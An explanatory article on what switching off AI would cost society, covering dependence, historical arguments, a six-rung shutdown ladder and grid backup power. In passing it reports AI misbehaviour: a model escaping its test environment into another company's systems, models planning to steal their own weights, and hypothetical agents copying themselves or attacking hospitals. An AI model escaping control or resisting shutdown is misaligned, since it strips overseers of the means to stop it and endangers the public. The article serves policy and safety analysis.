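# What Switching Off AI Would Cost Society, and How That Cost Is Weighed

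## The claim that switching off AI would bring hardship

People often suggest that if an artificial intelligence (AI) system became dangerous, somebody could simply unplug it. The usual reply is that too much now depends on AI, and on the computers and power lines behind it, for anyone to do so without causing hardship. *Un-unpluggability*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong about what makes systems hard to shut down, reports that officials at the British Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office asked its author, "can we just unplug it?" *Idea*, a post on the same forum that proposes backup rules for AI services, argues that society may come to depend on widely deployed AI, and that shutting it down would then cause large disruptions.

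In July 2026, two members of the US House of Representatives, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, proposed a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act. Under it, companies that build the most powerful AI systems would have to keep a means of halting them. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* recounts that two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its internal models had got out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. In September, Jack Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, said that most AI laboratories already have ways "to pull the plug" and that lawmakers may need to require one. KBC's *Trump says AI safety fears a ‘hoax’* reported his remarks and the US president's rejection of any further safeguards.

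A shutdown, the deliberate stopping of an AI system, can cover a single model, everything one provider runs, a data center, a network, or a whole power grid. How much hardship follows depends heavily on which of these is shut down.

### What there is to switch off

A data centre is a building full of computers that runs online services, including AI models. When somebody asks ChatGPT a question on a phone, the phone only sends the question and displays the answer. If Anyone Builds It's *Can we just pull the plug?*, part of the online supplement to a book on AI risk, points out that turning off the phone does nothing to the model. The United States has more than 4,700 data centres, including those under development, and The Nation's *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers* reports a projection that data centres will use between 9.5 and 15.3 per cent of the country's electricity by 2030.

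Companies use these buildings both to train AI models and to run them. During training, thousands of chips process enormous quantities of text and other data, adjusting the numbers inside the model until its answers are good. Inference is running the trained model to answer requests. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) to train, but only a handful to run afterwards.

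Stopping training would cause less hardship than stopping inference, because nobody is using a model that is still being trained, while people may already rely on one that is running. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, therefore favours an international regime that bans training above a set size but lets existing models keep running unless they are dangerous. The hardship objection is much weaker against such a proposal, although investors who paid for new data centres expecting better models would still lose money.

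Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would endanger life, safety or the economy, such as power, water, hospitals, payments and communications. These systems depend on one another. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) traces the links from electricity to communications, from communications to logistics, finance and the emergency services, and from logistics to food and health care. A failure in one system can therefore cause failures in the systems that rely on it. This is called a cascading failure, though a link between two systems does not show that a failure will spread from one to the other.

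People usually want a switch in case they lose control of an AI system, meaning that human oversight no longer constrains it. In the simplest case, the operators order the system to stop and it carries on, or copies of it are running on machines they cannot reach. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a less obvious case, in which an organisation keeps its legal authority over a system and physical access to the machines but can hardly intervene, because it has no other way of getting the work done. If they are right, dependence on AI increases the hardship a shutdown would cause and is also one of the ways people could lose control.

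### The argument step by step

Written out in full, the reply has four premises:

1. People depend on electricity and digital services.
2. AI is part of those services, or nobody can separate it from them.
3. Switching AI off would therefore stop things that people need.
4. The harm from that is large compared with the danger that switching AI off would avert.

Hardly anyone disputes that people depend on electricity and digital services. For *The Day the Cloud Evaporated* (2026), a blogger had Google's Gemini model describe life after a collapse of the data centres. The description covers maps and GPS, nearly all office work, bank cards, news and social media. It doesn't mention AI, although the blogger had not asked Gemini to leave it out. The blogger remarks that most people could do without AI's funny pictures but would mind losing their photographs and e-mail. This supports the first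 premise, that people depend on these services, but not the claim that switching off AI would bring hardship. Anyone who lists failed bank cards among the effects of switching off an AI model still has to explain why the cards would depend on the model.

One possible explanation is that a bank has built the model into the payment service, so payments cannot go through without it. Another is that the model and the payment service share a building, a network or a power supply, so shutting off what they share stops both. If they only share infrastructure, engineers can look for a selective shutdown, one that stops the intended AI system and leaves other services running. Even a perfectly selective shutdown would stop payments if the model is built into the payment service.

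Business warnings mostly concern AI models that firms have built into their work. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, published in October 2026, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio says that if a model suddenly became unavailable, workflows "could be disrupted overnight". Darren Guccione of Keeper Security thinks smaller companies are more exposed, because they have less money to spend on several models and are likely to rely on the same frontier ones. Both men work for companies that sell security products to businesses, and neither says how many services would stop, so their remarks are weak evidence of how large the disruption would be.

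The harm from switching off AI would vary enormously, depending on what the AI does and whether people can take over its work. Suppose a firm of thirty people relies on one AI model for all its daily work, and the provider withdraws the model at noon. If the firm arranges holiday lettings, the staff answer the afternoon's messages themselves and go home late. If it prepares payrolls, and nobody there remembers how to do it by hand, several hundred people may wait a week for their wages. If it sets medication doses for hospital patients, and the hospitals have no one on duty who can take over, some of the patients may die. *Idea* gives a similar range of examples, from students who use ChatGPT as a tutor, whom a temporary shutdown would barely harm, to AI systems that control medication, coordinate food supplies or run nuclear power plants. *Idea* imagines a future in which AI does such work,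 and was written after about fifteen hours' thought on the subject.

The outcome for the firm depends on the kind of work it does and on whether it has a fallback, such as a backup system, an older model or a manual procedure, that keeps the service going. *Idea*, written when GPT-5 was still hypothetical, describes how one might work. A company uses GPT-5, over a connection to OpenAI, to watch for cyberattacks. OpenAI receives credible reports that copies of GPT-5 are planning an attack of their own, so it sends the company's requests to the older GPT-4 instead, and the company puts human specialists on call. GPT-5 returns once OpenAI has stopped the threat and fixed the fault. Until then, the company's defences are weaker but still in place. The arrangement depends on both companies having tested it beforehand and on GPT-4 being trustworthy. It would not help if OpenAI's whole service went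 down, because GPT-4 would be unavailable too.

The argument that switching off AI would bring hardship depends mostly on how that hardship compares with the danger, a comparison its proponents often leave unstated. A shutdown can do real harm and still be justified if it averts a greater danger. Barlet comes closest to arguing that the hardship would be greater when he tells ITPro that a kill switch could cause economic harm if somebody triggered it too aggressively or without clear standards. He has a point about false alarms, since a shutdown that averts no danger is not worth any hardship. Barnett takes the opposite view. He grants that the most visible downsides of restraint will grow as AI becomes part of the economy, the military and daily life, but holds that the risks of continuing would probably outweigh them. This is his judgement, and he doesn't quantify either side. He is also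 writing about halting the development of systems that could lead to catastrophe, so his view, even if correct, would not justify a shutdown every time a model misbehaves.

### "Nobody should" and "nobody will"

People draw two conclusions from the four premises, often without noticing that they differ. One is that nobody *should* switch AI off, because doing so would cause more harm than it prevents. This is a judgement about what is best, and it fails if the danger outweighs the hardship. The other is that nobody *will* switch AI off, because no one will accept the hardship. This is a prediction about conduct, and it can come true even if the danger outweighs the hardship, provided that the hardship is plain enough to the people who can switch AI off or to people who can stop them.

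*Un-unpluggability* distinguishes the damage that switching off AI would do from the resistance it would provoke. The essay compares AI to institutions called "too big to fail", which support so many other valuable things that removing them would damage those things as well. This damage makes unplugging AI less desirable. It also gives the people who would lose a livelihood or a comfort a reason to resist. The essay says the resistance probably matters more, and points to energy production, where people who stand to lose have delayed action on climate risk even though the case for it is relatively clear. It also predicts that emotional attachment to AI systems, and misplaced concern for their welfare, may produce about as much resistance as economic need.

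The claim that "nobody will" switch an AI system off can be true even when the claim that "nobody should" is false. Let H be the total hardship of a shutdown, p the chance of catastrophe that the shutdown removes, and D the damage the catastrophe would do. Judged by expected costs alone, somebody should switch the system off if p × D is greater than H. Suppose, with invented figures, that withdrawing a model for a month costs society $200 million, half of it falling on the provider, and removes a one-in-a-hundred chance of a $100 billion catastrophe. The expected damage averted is $1 billion, five times the hardship, so somebody should switch the model off. But a provider worth $5 billion can lose no more than that in the catastrophe, so its expected loss from leaving the model on is $50 million. Withdrawing the model would cost it a certain $100 million, so a provider that considers only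 its own interest leaves the model running.

*Idea* makes the same point without numbers: the profits of normal operation go largely to developers and their customers, while a catastrophe would fall on everyone. Beliefs matter as well as money, because an official who thinks the fears are a hoax, as President Trump says he does, will see no reason to accept any loss, however large p really is.

The industry's behavior gives some support to the prediction that nobody will switch AI off. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* argues that companies are reluctant to shut down a source of revenue, and that when they observed models planning to steal their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), they found reasons to dismiss each incident and kept the models online. The supplement is a work of advocacy, but Michael Vermeer, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a policy research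 institute, has reached a similar view of the incentives. He told Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, a *Scientific American* article of September 2026, that a local cut-off is "probably technically trivial" to make, but that "the incentives are just not aligned" to use one, because a shutdown would hurt a company's operations and its position against competitors. Still, "nobody will" is too strong as a general rule. Sienicki and Sienicki regard the pressure to keep a system running as real but do not think it must prevail, because independent fallbacks, staff who still know the work and rehearsed procedures all make an interruption less harmful, and so acceptable to more people.

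Both conclusions assume that somebody *could* switch the system off. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, a simple off switch works only if people recognise the dangerous activity in time, trace it to machines they can reach, and interrupt it without creating an even greater hazard. Only the last of these conditions concerns hardship. The first two would fail if a smarter-than-human AI copied itself elsewhere before its operators noticed, a danger raised in *If Anyone Builds It*. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) consider it relatively straightforward, technically, to shut down AI that is confined to data centres, but much harder once it has spread to personal computers. Many organisations are unprepared even for the easier case. In a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, cited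 by ITPro, 79 per cent had no tested means of shutting down an active AI agent in real time.

If an AI system escapes and spreads far enough, stopping it would mean stopping much else, which would cause hardship. Barnett mentions a RAND report on the most extreme countermeasures, including shutting down the global internet and setting off high-altitude electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics on the ground. Such measures would disrupt payment systems and hospitals even if neither used AI, because both depend on the affected networks and equipment.

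## What it means to depend on a technology

In the strict sense, people depend on a technology when losing it would cause serious harm because no adequate substitute is ready in time. The claim that switching off AI would bring hardship requires this sense of the word, which is narrower than everyday use. A surgeon who loses electricity during an operation and a student who loses ChatGPT while writing an essay may both say they depended on it, but only the surgeon's patient is in danger.

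People depend on a technology if losing it would cause serious harm before they could get a substitute working. How long that takes depends partly on whether they still know how to manage without the technology. For example, a water company might let an AI model decide when to run its pumps. If the model became unavailable, the storage tanks would supply the town for two days. The operators could schedule the pumps by hand, but they have not done so for years and would need ten days to relearn how. The company therefore depends on the model, and losing it would leave the town without a reliable water supply for eight days. If the operators had practised every month, they might be able to take over in an hour, and the water supply would not be interrupted.

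Know-how deserves a separate question because its loss is easy to miss. An auditor can count the generators in a yard but may not notice that the last person who could run the pumps by hand has retired.

People depend on a technology when losing it would do them serious harm, though they often confuse dependence with heavy use. Millions of people stream films every evening and would merely be bored if the service failed. A hospital's emergency generator may run for only an hour a year, but patients may die if it fails in that hour. Habit also differs from dependence, because it makes losing a technology unpleasant but not dangerous. Someone who has a chatbot word every e-mail will feel clumsy for a few days after losing it, and may fight hard to keep it, but will still get the e-mails written.

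Lock-in means that leaving a technology is possible but expensive. A firm that has kept its accounts in one supplier's software for twenty years may face a large bill for moving them, but the old software keeps working while the firm decides. If the software suddenly failed, the firm might get through a month on paper, in which case it is locked in but not dependent. A patient on a ventilator depends on the machine without being locked in, because another maker's ventilator at the bedside would work just as well.

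### Electricity, satellite navigation, bank cards and chatbots

People in cities depend on electricity under any reading of the definition. Without it they lose pumped water, refrigeration and most heating. Batteries and generators can power some buildings for hours or days, but no city has enough of them for everyone. Few households still know how to store food or heat a flat without electricity. People in a farmhouse with a hand pump and a wood stove would cope much better, so even dependence on electricity varies from one user to another.

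A driver who loses satellite navigation can usually get by with road signs, a map or help from a passer-by and arrive late, so the driver's reliance is mostly habit. But navigation satellites also broadcast very precise time, which telephone networks and power grids use to keep their equipment synchronized. Backup clocks can take over for a while before they drift too far. A network operator may therefore depend on the satellites, because the loss is larger and the substitute is temporary.

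A society depends much less on bank cards if people can still pay in cash. When card terminals fail, a shopper with cash can buy dinner, provided that the shop still accepts it and has change. But if cards work so well that most customers stop carrying cash, shops have less reason to keep change and banks have less reason to keep cash machines, so cash can become harder to use as a substitute. Cash machines also need power and a network connection, so they may fail along with the cards.

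Most people who lose access to a chatbot would just take longer to do the same work. They can ask a colleague, use a search engine or another company's chatbot, or do the work themselves, and nearly every adult user remembers a time before chatbots. Their heavy use is a habit, but it can become dependence where an employer has dismissed the people who used to do the work, or where skills fade through disuse. Researchers have measured this loss of skill among doctors who work with AI.

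### From steam engines to thinking machines

The argument that people can no longer do without their machines is older than the computer. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, Samuel Butler called on people to destroy every machine. He expected readers to object that this was impossible, and replied that the objection "at once proves that the mischief is already done."

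Nine years later Butler published a more careful version in *Erewhon*, a satirical novel about a country that has got rid of its machines. In a treatise, one of the inhabitants imagines every machine vanishing at once, down to knives and clothing, along with all knowledge of how to make more. He says people would be "extinct in six weeks", apart from a few miserable stragglers. Almost everyone dies in this thought experiment because the know-how vanishes along with the machines, which would not happen in any real shutdown.

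His argument about steam power, in the novel's chapter *The Machines*, is harder to dismiss. He argues that suddenly withdrawing steam would not return people to their earlier way of life, because steam has allowed the population to grow. The effect would be like doubling the population overnight with no extra food. The fact that people once managed without a technology therefore doesn't show that they could do so again, since the old methods may still work but feed only half as many people.

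The treatise's author accepts the hardship and wants the machines destroyed anyway, because he thinks they will otherwise gradually supersede humankind. His one serious opponent replies that machines are limbs that people keep outside their bodies. A spade lengthens the forearm, and a train is a giant foot that five hundred people can own together. On that view, needing machines is no more sinister than needing legs, and destroying them would be an amputation. The Erewhonians side with the destroyers and, after years of argument, scrap every invention of the previous 271 years. Civil wars then nearly ruin the country. The wars are fictional, so they aren't evidence of what giving up machines would do, but Butler had already set the hardship of stopping against the danger of carrying on.

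In May 1951, the British mathematician Alan Turing brought up the off switch in a talk on BBC radio's Third Programme, part of a series by British computing pioneers (Jones, 2004, *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*). He supposed that machines might come to think better than people do. Even if people could keep them subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", he thought that humans as a species would feel greatly humbled (Gonçalves, 2023, *Irony with a Point*).

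Turing was talking about humiliation, so his remark does not support the hardship argument. He did not suggest that turning off the power would deprive anyone of anything, and it hardly would have in 1951, when Britain had only a handful of computers. In another talk from about the same year, he said that we should expect machines to take control eventually, in the way that Butler's *Erewhon* describes. Butler's machines gain power by being useful, so Turing may have been hinting at dependence, but he did not elaborate. Gonçalves reads both talks as satire with a serious purpose, aimed especially at intellectuals who feared for their position.

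The bleakest version of the argument is in *Industrial Society and Its Future* (1995), the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematician who had killed three people with home-made bombs. Kaczynski supposed that people would hand more and more decisions to machines, simply because the machines' decisions brought better results. Eventually the decisions needed to keep society running might become too complex for people to make intelligently. By then people would depend so heavily on the machines that "turning them off would amount to suicide."

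Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, came across this passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and reprinted it in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay for Wired (2000). He condemned Kaczynski's crimes but saw some merit in the reasoning. *Technological Slavery*, a collection of Kaczynski's writings, opens with Joy's recollection of handing friends Kurzweil's book and watching their reaction when they learned who had written the passage. In a July 2000 reply, Karin (2000), the director of an American supercomputing partnership, noted that Joy's essay was "getting a lot of buzz" and that Joy had aired the same worries on CNN.

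Kaczynski's passage is a conditional forecast. He also describes a second possibility, in which people keep control of the machines, and gives no evidence that the first is likelier. Elsewhere in the manifesto he makes a more useful point about know-how, distinguishing small-scale technology from technology that needs a large organisation behind it. His example of the latter is the refrigerator, which a handful of local craftsmen could hardly build without factory-made parts or a modern machine shop. This is a good reason to fear the collapse of industry but a poor reason to fear the withdrawal of an AI model, which leaves the factories, machine shops and engineers in place.

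Butler's treatise and Kaczynski both argued for stopping the machines soon, because dependence would make stopping more painful the longer people waited. People who now answer "just unplug it" by pointing to the hardship this would cause make the same observation, but often don't draw the same conclusion.

### Finding out too late

In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner traces his interest in the subject to a December 1964 speech at the University of California, Berkeley, in which a speaker urged students to put their bodies upon the gears and levers of the machine and make it stop. The book explains why stopping one part of a large technical system can stop much of the rest. The system's specialised parts depend on each other, so losing one important link can halt the others even though nothing is wrong with them. For example, a bakery with flour and staff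 can't bake if the gas for its ovens fails.

Users seldom notice these links while everything works. Winner therefore proposed what he called epistemological Luddism, after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. He wanted people to take some technologies apart, or agree to live without them for a time, and learn from the discomfort what had come to depend on them. The water company, for example, could switch the model off on an announced day and time how long the operators took to set the pumps correctly. An afternoon's trial won't reveal a harm that begins on the third day, and no hospital would try it on its oxygen supply. But the method replaces guesses about s and h with measurements, which Butler and Kaczynski did not have.

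The British scholar David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, other things have come to depend on it, and changing it has become slow and expensive. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma. He advised people to stop relying on foresight and to favour technologies they can still correct if problems emerge.

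Collingridge's dilemma has exceptions. Refrigerators and spray cans all over the world contained chlorofluorocarbons when scientists found that these gases were destroying the ozone layer, but governments still phased them out from the late 1980s on, as manufacturers switched to other chemicals. The switch was expensive, but adequate substitutes were available before the old products were withdrawn. The dilemma describes lock-in at least as much as dependence, and an expensive change is sometimes worth making.

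### What makes a system hard to unplug

Dependence is only one of the reasons why a system may be hard to switch off. Oliver Sourbut, whose essay *Un-unpluggability* grew out of his meeting with British officials, lists six:

- **Rapidity:** the system gains power faster than people can react.
- **Imperceptibility:** people fail to notice its growing power, or its harmful aims.
- **Robustness:** it has no single point of failure, so stopping one part leaves the rest running.
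- **Dependence:** other valuable things rest on it and would suffer if it went.
- **Defence:** it can resist or deter a shutdown, by means that run from weapons and hacking to propaganda and legal protection.
- **Expansionism:** it copies itself, spreads or grows.

Dependence is a fact about society, and a system needs no special ability for it to arise. Robustness and expansionism are mainly facts about the system, which an engineer could study without knowing who uses it. Rapidity and imperceptibility involve both, because a system is too fast or unnoticed only relative to particular people. Defence is also mixed, since it can come from the system's own ability to break into computers or from laws that protect the system.

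The difference affects which remedy will work. A waterworks that has lost its operators needs people who can run it, however obedient its AI models are, and retraining those people won't stop a model that has copied itself abroad. Sourbut suggests that people avoid relying on capable but unproven systems, or else plan how to relieve the harm when they have to shut one down, but he admits that he sees no clear remedy for robustness. He also thinks that developers competing for customers have a commercial reason to build systems that are fast, robust and hard to do without. If so, dependence will often grow even when no person or machine wants to prevent a shutdown.

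In an October 2026 paper, Sienicki and Sienicki ask whether people who have handed work to AI can take it back in practice. The water company's contract may let it cancel the AI service at any time, but that right is of little use if nobody on its staff can schedule the pumps.

Sienicki and Sienicki treat dependence as one of six factors that affect whether people can intervene. The others are whether people can find the dangerous process, observe what it does, get effective authority to act, isolate the parts that matter, and call on an independent fallback. They present the ability to intervene as a function of these factors, but do not say how the factors combine and do not measure any of them. Their point about independent fallbacks can be applied to extra copies of a model, which may keep a service going when one machine breaks but do not help if people need to stop the model itself.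 The copies also give operators more to find.

### Does the strong version hold?

Kaczynski's sentence about suicide is the strongest form of the dependence argument. It would be true of AI only if people could not live without machines and AI were one of the machines they could not live without. AI would also have to disappear faster than anyone could replace it, and people would have to have no workable way left to do its work themselves.

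People in general clearly need machines. About eight billion people live on food that farmers grow, move and store with machines, and Butler's point about population applies more strongly today than it did in Victorian times.

People can depend on machines in general without needing any particular one, just as a person can need food without needing bread. Hospitals, banks and waterworks managed without ChatGPT until it appeared in November 2022, and many of the people who ran them then are still at work. Chatbots have not made the world's population grow in the way Butler thought steam had made Britain's grow. The general argument that people need machines therefore proves very little about a recent AI model. Anyone who claims that people depend on such a model has to show what they would lose without it and why they could not replace it in time.

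The advantage of being new shrinks over time, however, and it can disappear in a day. If a payment network has run on the same software for thirty years and its owner replaces the part that approves payments with an AI model, everybody who depended on the old software now depends on the model, unless the owner keeps the old software in working order. One reader of Sourbut's essay fears a similar problem on a larger scale, in which people come to rely on many narrow AI systems and a far more capable and dangerous one then emerges within them, when switching them off has already become unthinkable. That scenario is speculative, but the payment network example requires only a software upgrade.

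A substitute for a technology has to be adequate, but it need not be as good as what it replaces. Operators who schedule pumps by hand may waste electricity and still deliver the water. Kaczynski treats a worse method as if it were fatal when he suggests that machines might make decisions too complex for people. In some cases, however, no human method will do. Some modern fighter aircraft are unstable by design, and their computers correct the controls faster than any pilot could. Switching off those computers in flight could well kill the pilot, though switching them off on the runway would do no harm.

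The aircraft also shows why the speed of withdrawal matters so much. Butler's author wrote of withdrawing steam *suddenly*. Railways did give up steam engines, but diesel and electric ones replaced them over several decades, and no anarchy followed. With n days' notice, the water company is in trouble only if s is greater than h + n. Since it needs ten days and its tanks hold two days' water, eight days' notice is enough, provided the operators start practising the day the notice arrives. If nobody anywhere remembers how to do the work, s may be years, and a week's notice will make little difference.

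A gradual withdrawal therefore defeats the strong version in most cases, but it suits some dangers better than others. A government phasing out a kind of model because of what its successors might do can allow a year, although that also gives the people who profit from the model time to organise against the decision. Operators who discover that a model is attacking other companies' computers may have only minutes. With so little notice, somebody must already have built and tested fallbacks.

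## What else stops when AI is switched off

A developer can stop one AI model and leave every other program on the same machines running, but cutting a town's electricity to stop that model also stops the town's lifts, refrigerators and traffic lights. The second premise of the hardship argument, that AI is part of the services people need or inseparable from them, is therefore true of only some shutdowns.

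Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, arrange the responses to an out-of-control AI system on a ladder with six rungs:

1. The developer, or the company using the system, monitors it and detects the problem.
2. The developer or a cloud provider voluntarily disconnects the system from the network, or revokes its credentials (the passwords and digital keys that let it into other systems).
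3. The developer shuts down the model.
4. The operator of the data centre shuts down the facility.
5. The authorities compel network companies to cut the facility's connections.
6. A utility, a grid operator or the government disconnects the facility from the electricity grid.

Cutting the power comes last because it is the least precise step and does the most harm. The earliest steps harm few people other than the AI system's own users, but shutting off networks or power lines harms very many people, because these also serve those who have nothing to do with the system.

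### One model, or everything a provider runs

Suppose an AI agent pays a firm's invoices and starts sending money to the wrong accounts. If the cloud provider revokes the agent's credentials, the agent keeps running but can no longer reach the bank. The firm's suppliers wait until somebody pays them by hand, and the provider's other customers notice nothing.

Shutting down the model itself takes a little more work. The developer stops passing users' requests to it and clears it from the memory of its chips, which can then run something else. The German broadcaster DW, in its coverage of the AI Kill Switch Act, likewise explains that a company would disable or throttle several technical processes rather than throw a physical switch.

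The strongest systems run across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Companies are therefore building several layers of defence that detect suspicious behaviour, stop the agents responsible and shut down the computing resources they use. OpenAI, which overhauled its procedures after its agents broke into Hugging Face, says it wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". An automatic procedure could act before people had time to confer, but it would also act on false alarms, interrupting service for the model's users.

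Switching off AI may also affect people who have never opened a chatbot. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that AI systems carry out complex tasks in nearly every critical infrastructure sector, including emergency response, transport, telecommunications, banking and health care. The think tank worries about attacks on data centres and considers keeping them running nationally important. But the use of AI in a sector doesn't show how much would stop without it, since a hospital, for example, may use AI only to draft letters.

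A provider could also withdraw all its AI models at once, a step between the third and fourth rungs. It might do so if it could not tell which model was causing the trouble, or if it no longer trusted its own control systems. Customers could not fall back on an older model, but the provider's other services, such as e-mail and file storage, could keep running unless they relied on one of the withdrawn models.

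All of this affects only the copies that the provider controls. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI also runs on phones, laptops and other networks, so people would have to find all of it before switching it off.

### A building with other tenants

Many data centres have more than one occupant. In a colocation data centre, different companies rent space for their servers, as the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) explains. Even the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, use these facilities to expand quickly.

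Colgan and colleagues set their main scenario in a colocation data centre. A developer licenses its model to a mid-sized firm, which adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity. Over several weeks, the firm's agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and starts extracting payments that it calls consulting fees. The developer cannot switch the agent off because the licence gives it no control over the firm's version or the machines.

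The operator of a data centre can switch off an AI agent running there, but how much else stops depends on how carefully it does so. Suppose forty companies rent space in the building, and the agent occupies three of its eight hundred racks (the tall metal frames that hold servers). If the operator knows which three, it can switch off only those and leave the other tenants running, which would be a selective shutdown in the full sense. If it doesn't know, or doesn't trust its own records, it may have to switch off all eight hundred. A hospital's appointment system, a payroll company and an online shop might then go down because their servers are in the same building.

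Shutting down a data center would harm fewer outsiders if it belonged to a single AI developer. But because a trained model needs so few chips to run, Colgan and colleagues expect the sites that could run a dangerous system to be smaller, more numerous and less visible than the sites that could have trained it. Smaller deployments are also more likely to be in rented space in someone else's data center.

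An operator might refuse to act or be unreachable. A court order could overcome a refusal, but it would take time. Colgan and colleagues consider the courts the realistic route to a shutdown when private firms will not act voluntarily. Unlike a power cut, a court order could spare the other tenants, because a judge can name the customer whose machines must stop.

On the fifth rung, the authorities leave the computers running but cut them off from the network. They would have to reach the companies that carry the building's traffic, the internet exchanges where networks meet, and the colocation operator. One missed connection could defeat the effort. Colgan and colleagues describe the available legal powers as ill-suited, untested, or both.

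For the other tenants, losing the network is nearly as bad as losing the building. The hospital's appointment system would still be running, but no receptionist could open it. Recovery should be easier, though, because the machines have stayed on and only the connections need to be restored.

### How a data centre gets its power

A large data centre usually takes electricity from the grid through a high-voltage line and a substation, which lowers the voltage. If the supply fails or fluctuates too much, batteries inside the building take over within a fraction of a second. They typically last for minutes, long enough for diesel or gas generators to start. The generators then run for as long as they have fuel, and tankers can bring more.

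Some sites also have their own power plants. TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x*, published in November 2026, reports that Anthropic is investing $3.4 billion in on-site gas turbines. RAND's *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks* describes "bridge power", generators that supply a data centre until it gets full service from the grid. A utility could not cut off power to a data centre that has no grid connection, and a bill called the DATA Act would allow data centres to operate that way, according to the National Law Review.

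Suppose a utility cuts power at a substation that feeds a data centre, four thousand homes and a clinic. Most homes have neither batteries nor a generator, so they lose power at once. The data centre's batteries keep its computers running until its generators take over a minute later. By evening, the food in people's refrigerators is getting warm and the clinic is using its own small generator, but the AI model is still answering requests as usual. If the data centre has two days' fuel and no tanker comes, the model stops on the third day, and a power cut that long can kill people.

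If the data centre had its own line, as many large ones do, the utility could disconnect it without cutting power to the homes. The computers would keep running on generators, though, and shutting those down would require either getting into the building or getting the operator's help. An operator willing to help could switch off the right racks directly, without a power cut. Cutting the grid supply is therefore most useful against an operator who refuses, but that operator could keep the generators running by ordering more diesel.

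### What happened in Virginia

Backup power is a practical obstacle to a shutdown. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which it kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Northern Virginia, where data centres are especially dense, has had several such events.

In July 2024, equipment failed on a transmission line there, and 60 data centres drawing 1,500 megawatts left the grid at once and switched to their generators. Quartz (2026) takes these figures from an incident report by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation. The law firm Holland & Hart says the cause may have been a faulty surge protector, and credits the backup systems with preventing catastrophic shutdowns. In February 2025, about 40 data centres switched to backup power when another high-voltage line malfunctioned. They had been using enough electricity for more than a million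 homes, according to a Wall Street Journal report reproduced by alchristie in *The Tail Wagging the Dog*. The same report gives the number of data centres in the 2024 failure as about 70.

Those sites disconnected themselves. Their equipment detects disturbances on the grid and switches to backup power until the supply is stable again. In the summer of 2025, a fire knocked out a substation in Loudoun County, and the data centres it served used backup power for several days, according to bobgottlieb's *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*, which cites Virginia's environment department.

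The operators in Virginia wanted the computers running, and no official tried to stop them by turning back fuel tankers or sending police to the generator yard. The episodes show that a power cut alone may leave a site's computers running for days, but not how long they could keep running if a government were determined to close the site.

They also revealed a danger to everyone else on the grid. Power plants must produce almost exactly as much electricity as people are using at each moment. When a large group of users suddenly stops drawing power, the plants produce too much, and some may fail unless the grid operator quickly reduces their output. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and all or part of a dozen other states, managed this both times. Mike Bryson, its senior vice president of operations, told the Journal that the 2025 episode "didn't cause an emergency, but I would say it caused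 concern". Each time PJM had lost less than 2,000 megawatts of demand, and he wondered what would happen if it lost 3,000 or 5,000.

If officials disconnected a whole cluster of data centres without warning, they could cause the same imbalance, and in the worst case a cascading failure that blacked out homes on other lines. With some notice, the grid operator could avoid this by turning down the power plants first or disconnecting the sites one after another. But officials who cut the power because an AI system is attacking hospitals may not feel able to give much notice.

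### Whose electricity it is

A power cut over a wide area would mostly take electricity from users other than data centres. The insurance broker Howden, whose figures TechRadar reports, estimates that data centres accounted for 5 per cent of US grid capacity in 2025. On that estimate, a nationwide cut would take about 19 megawatts from other users for every megawatt it took from data centres. AI's share is smaller still, because data centres also run websites, e-mail, company databases and other services.

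Data centres share the grid with other users, even where they are most concentrated. The Wall Street Journal report cites a projection that they will use as much as 57 per cent of Virginia's electricity by 2030. If that is right, more than two-fifths of the electricity lost in a statewide cut would still have gone to homes, hospitals and other businesses, few of which have backup power comparable to a data centre's.

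Data centres do not dominate electricity demand worldwide either. ITIF's *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026) says they are not even the third-largest cause of the growth in global electricity use. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, uses this to argue against treating their consumption as a problem in itself. The finding also counts against turning off the grid as a way to turn off AI, because nearly everything that stopped would be something other than AI.

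### Who could order the power cut

Colgan and colleagues' main finding is that neither federal nor state authorities in the US could quickly and legally cut the electricity to an AI system that had escaped control. They call a grid cut-off a weak backstop at best. Besides the backup generators, they point to the difficulty of finding which building the system is running in and to uncertainty about which institution has the authority to act.

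Existing emergency powers were mostly designed to keep electricity flowing. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Department of Energy order the temporary connection of power plants and transmission lines during a war or an emergency, according to *The President and the Power Grid*, an article in the Michigan Law Review. It is not clear that this power also lets the department disconnect a customer.

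In August 2026, the grid operator PJM proposed an emergency procedure under which data centres would reduce their demand or switch to backup generators before any household lost power. But PJM said it did not currently have the authority to cut data centres' power and would need others to cooperate, according to a Reuters report quoted on Slashdot. Texas goes further by requiring large users, including data centres, to be able to cut their demand in a grid emergency, Mondaq reports.

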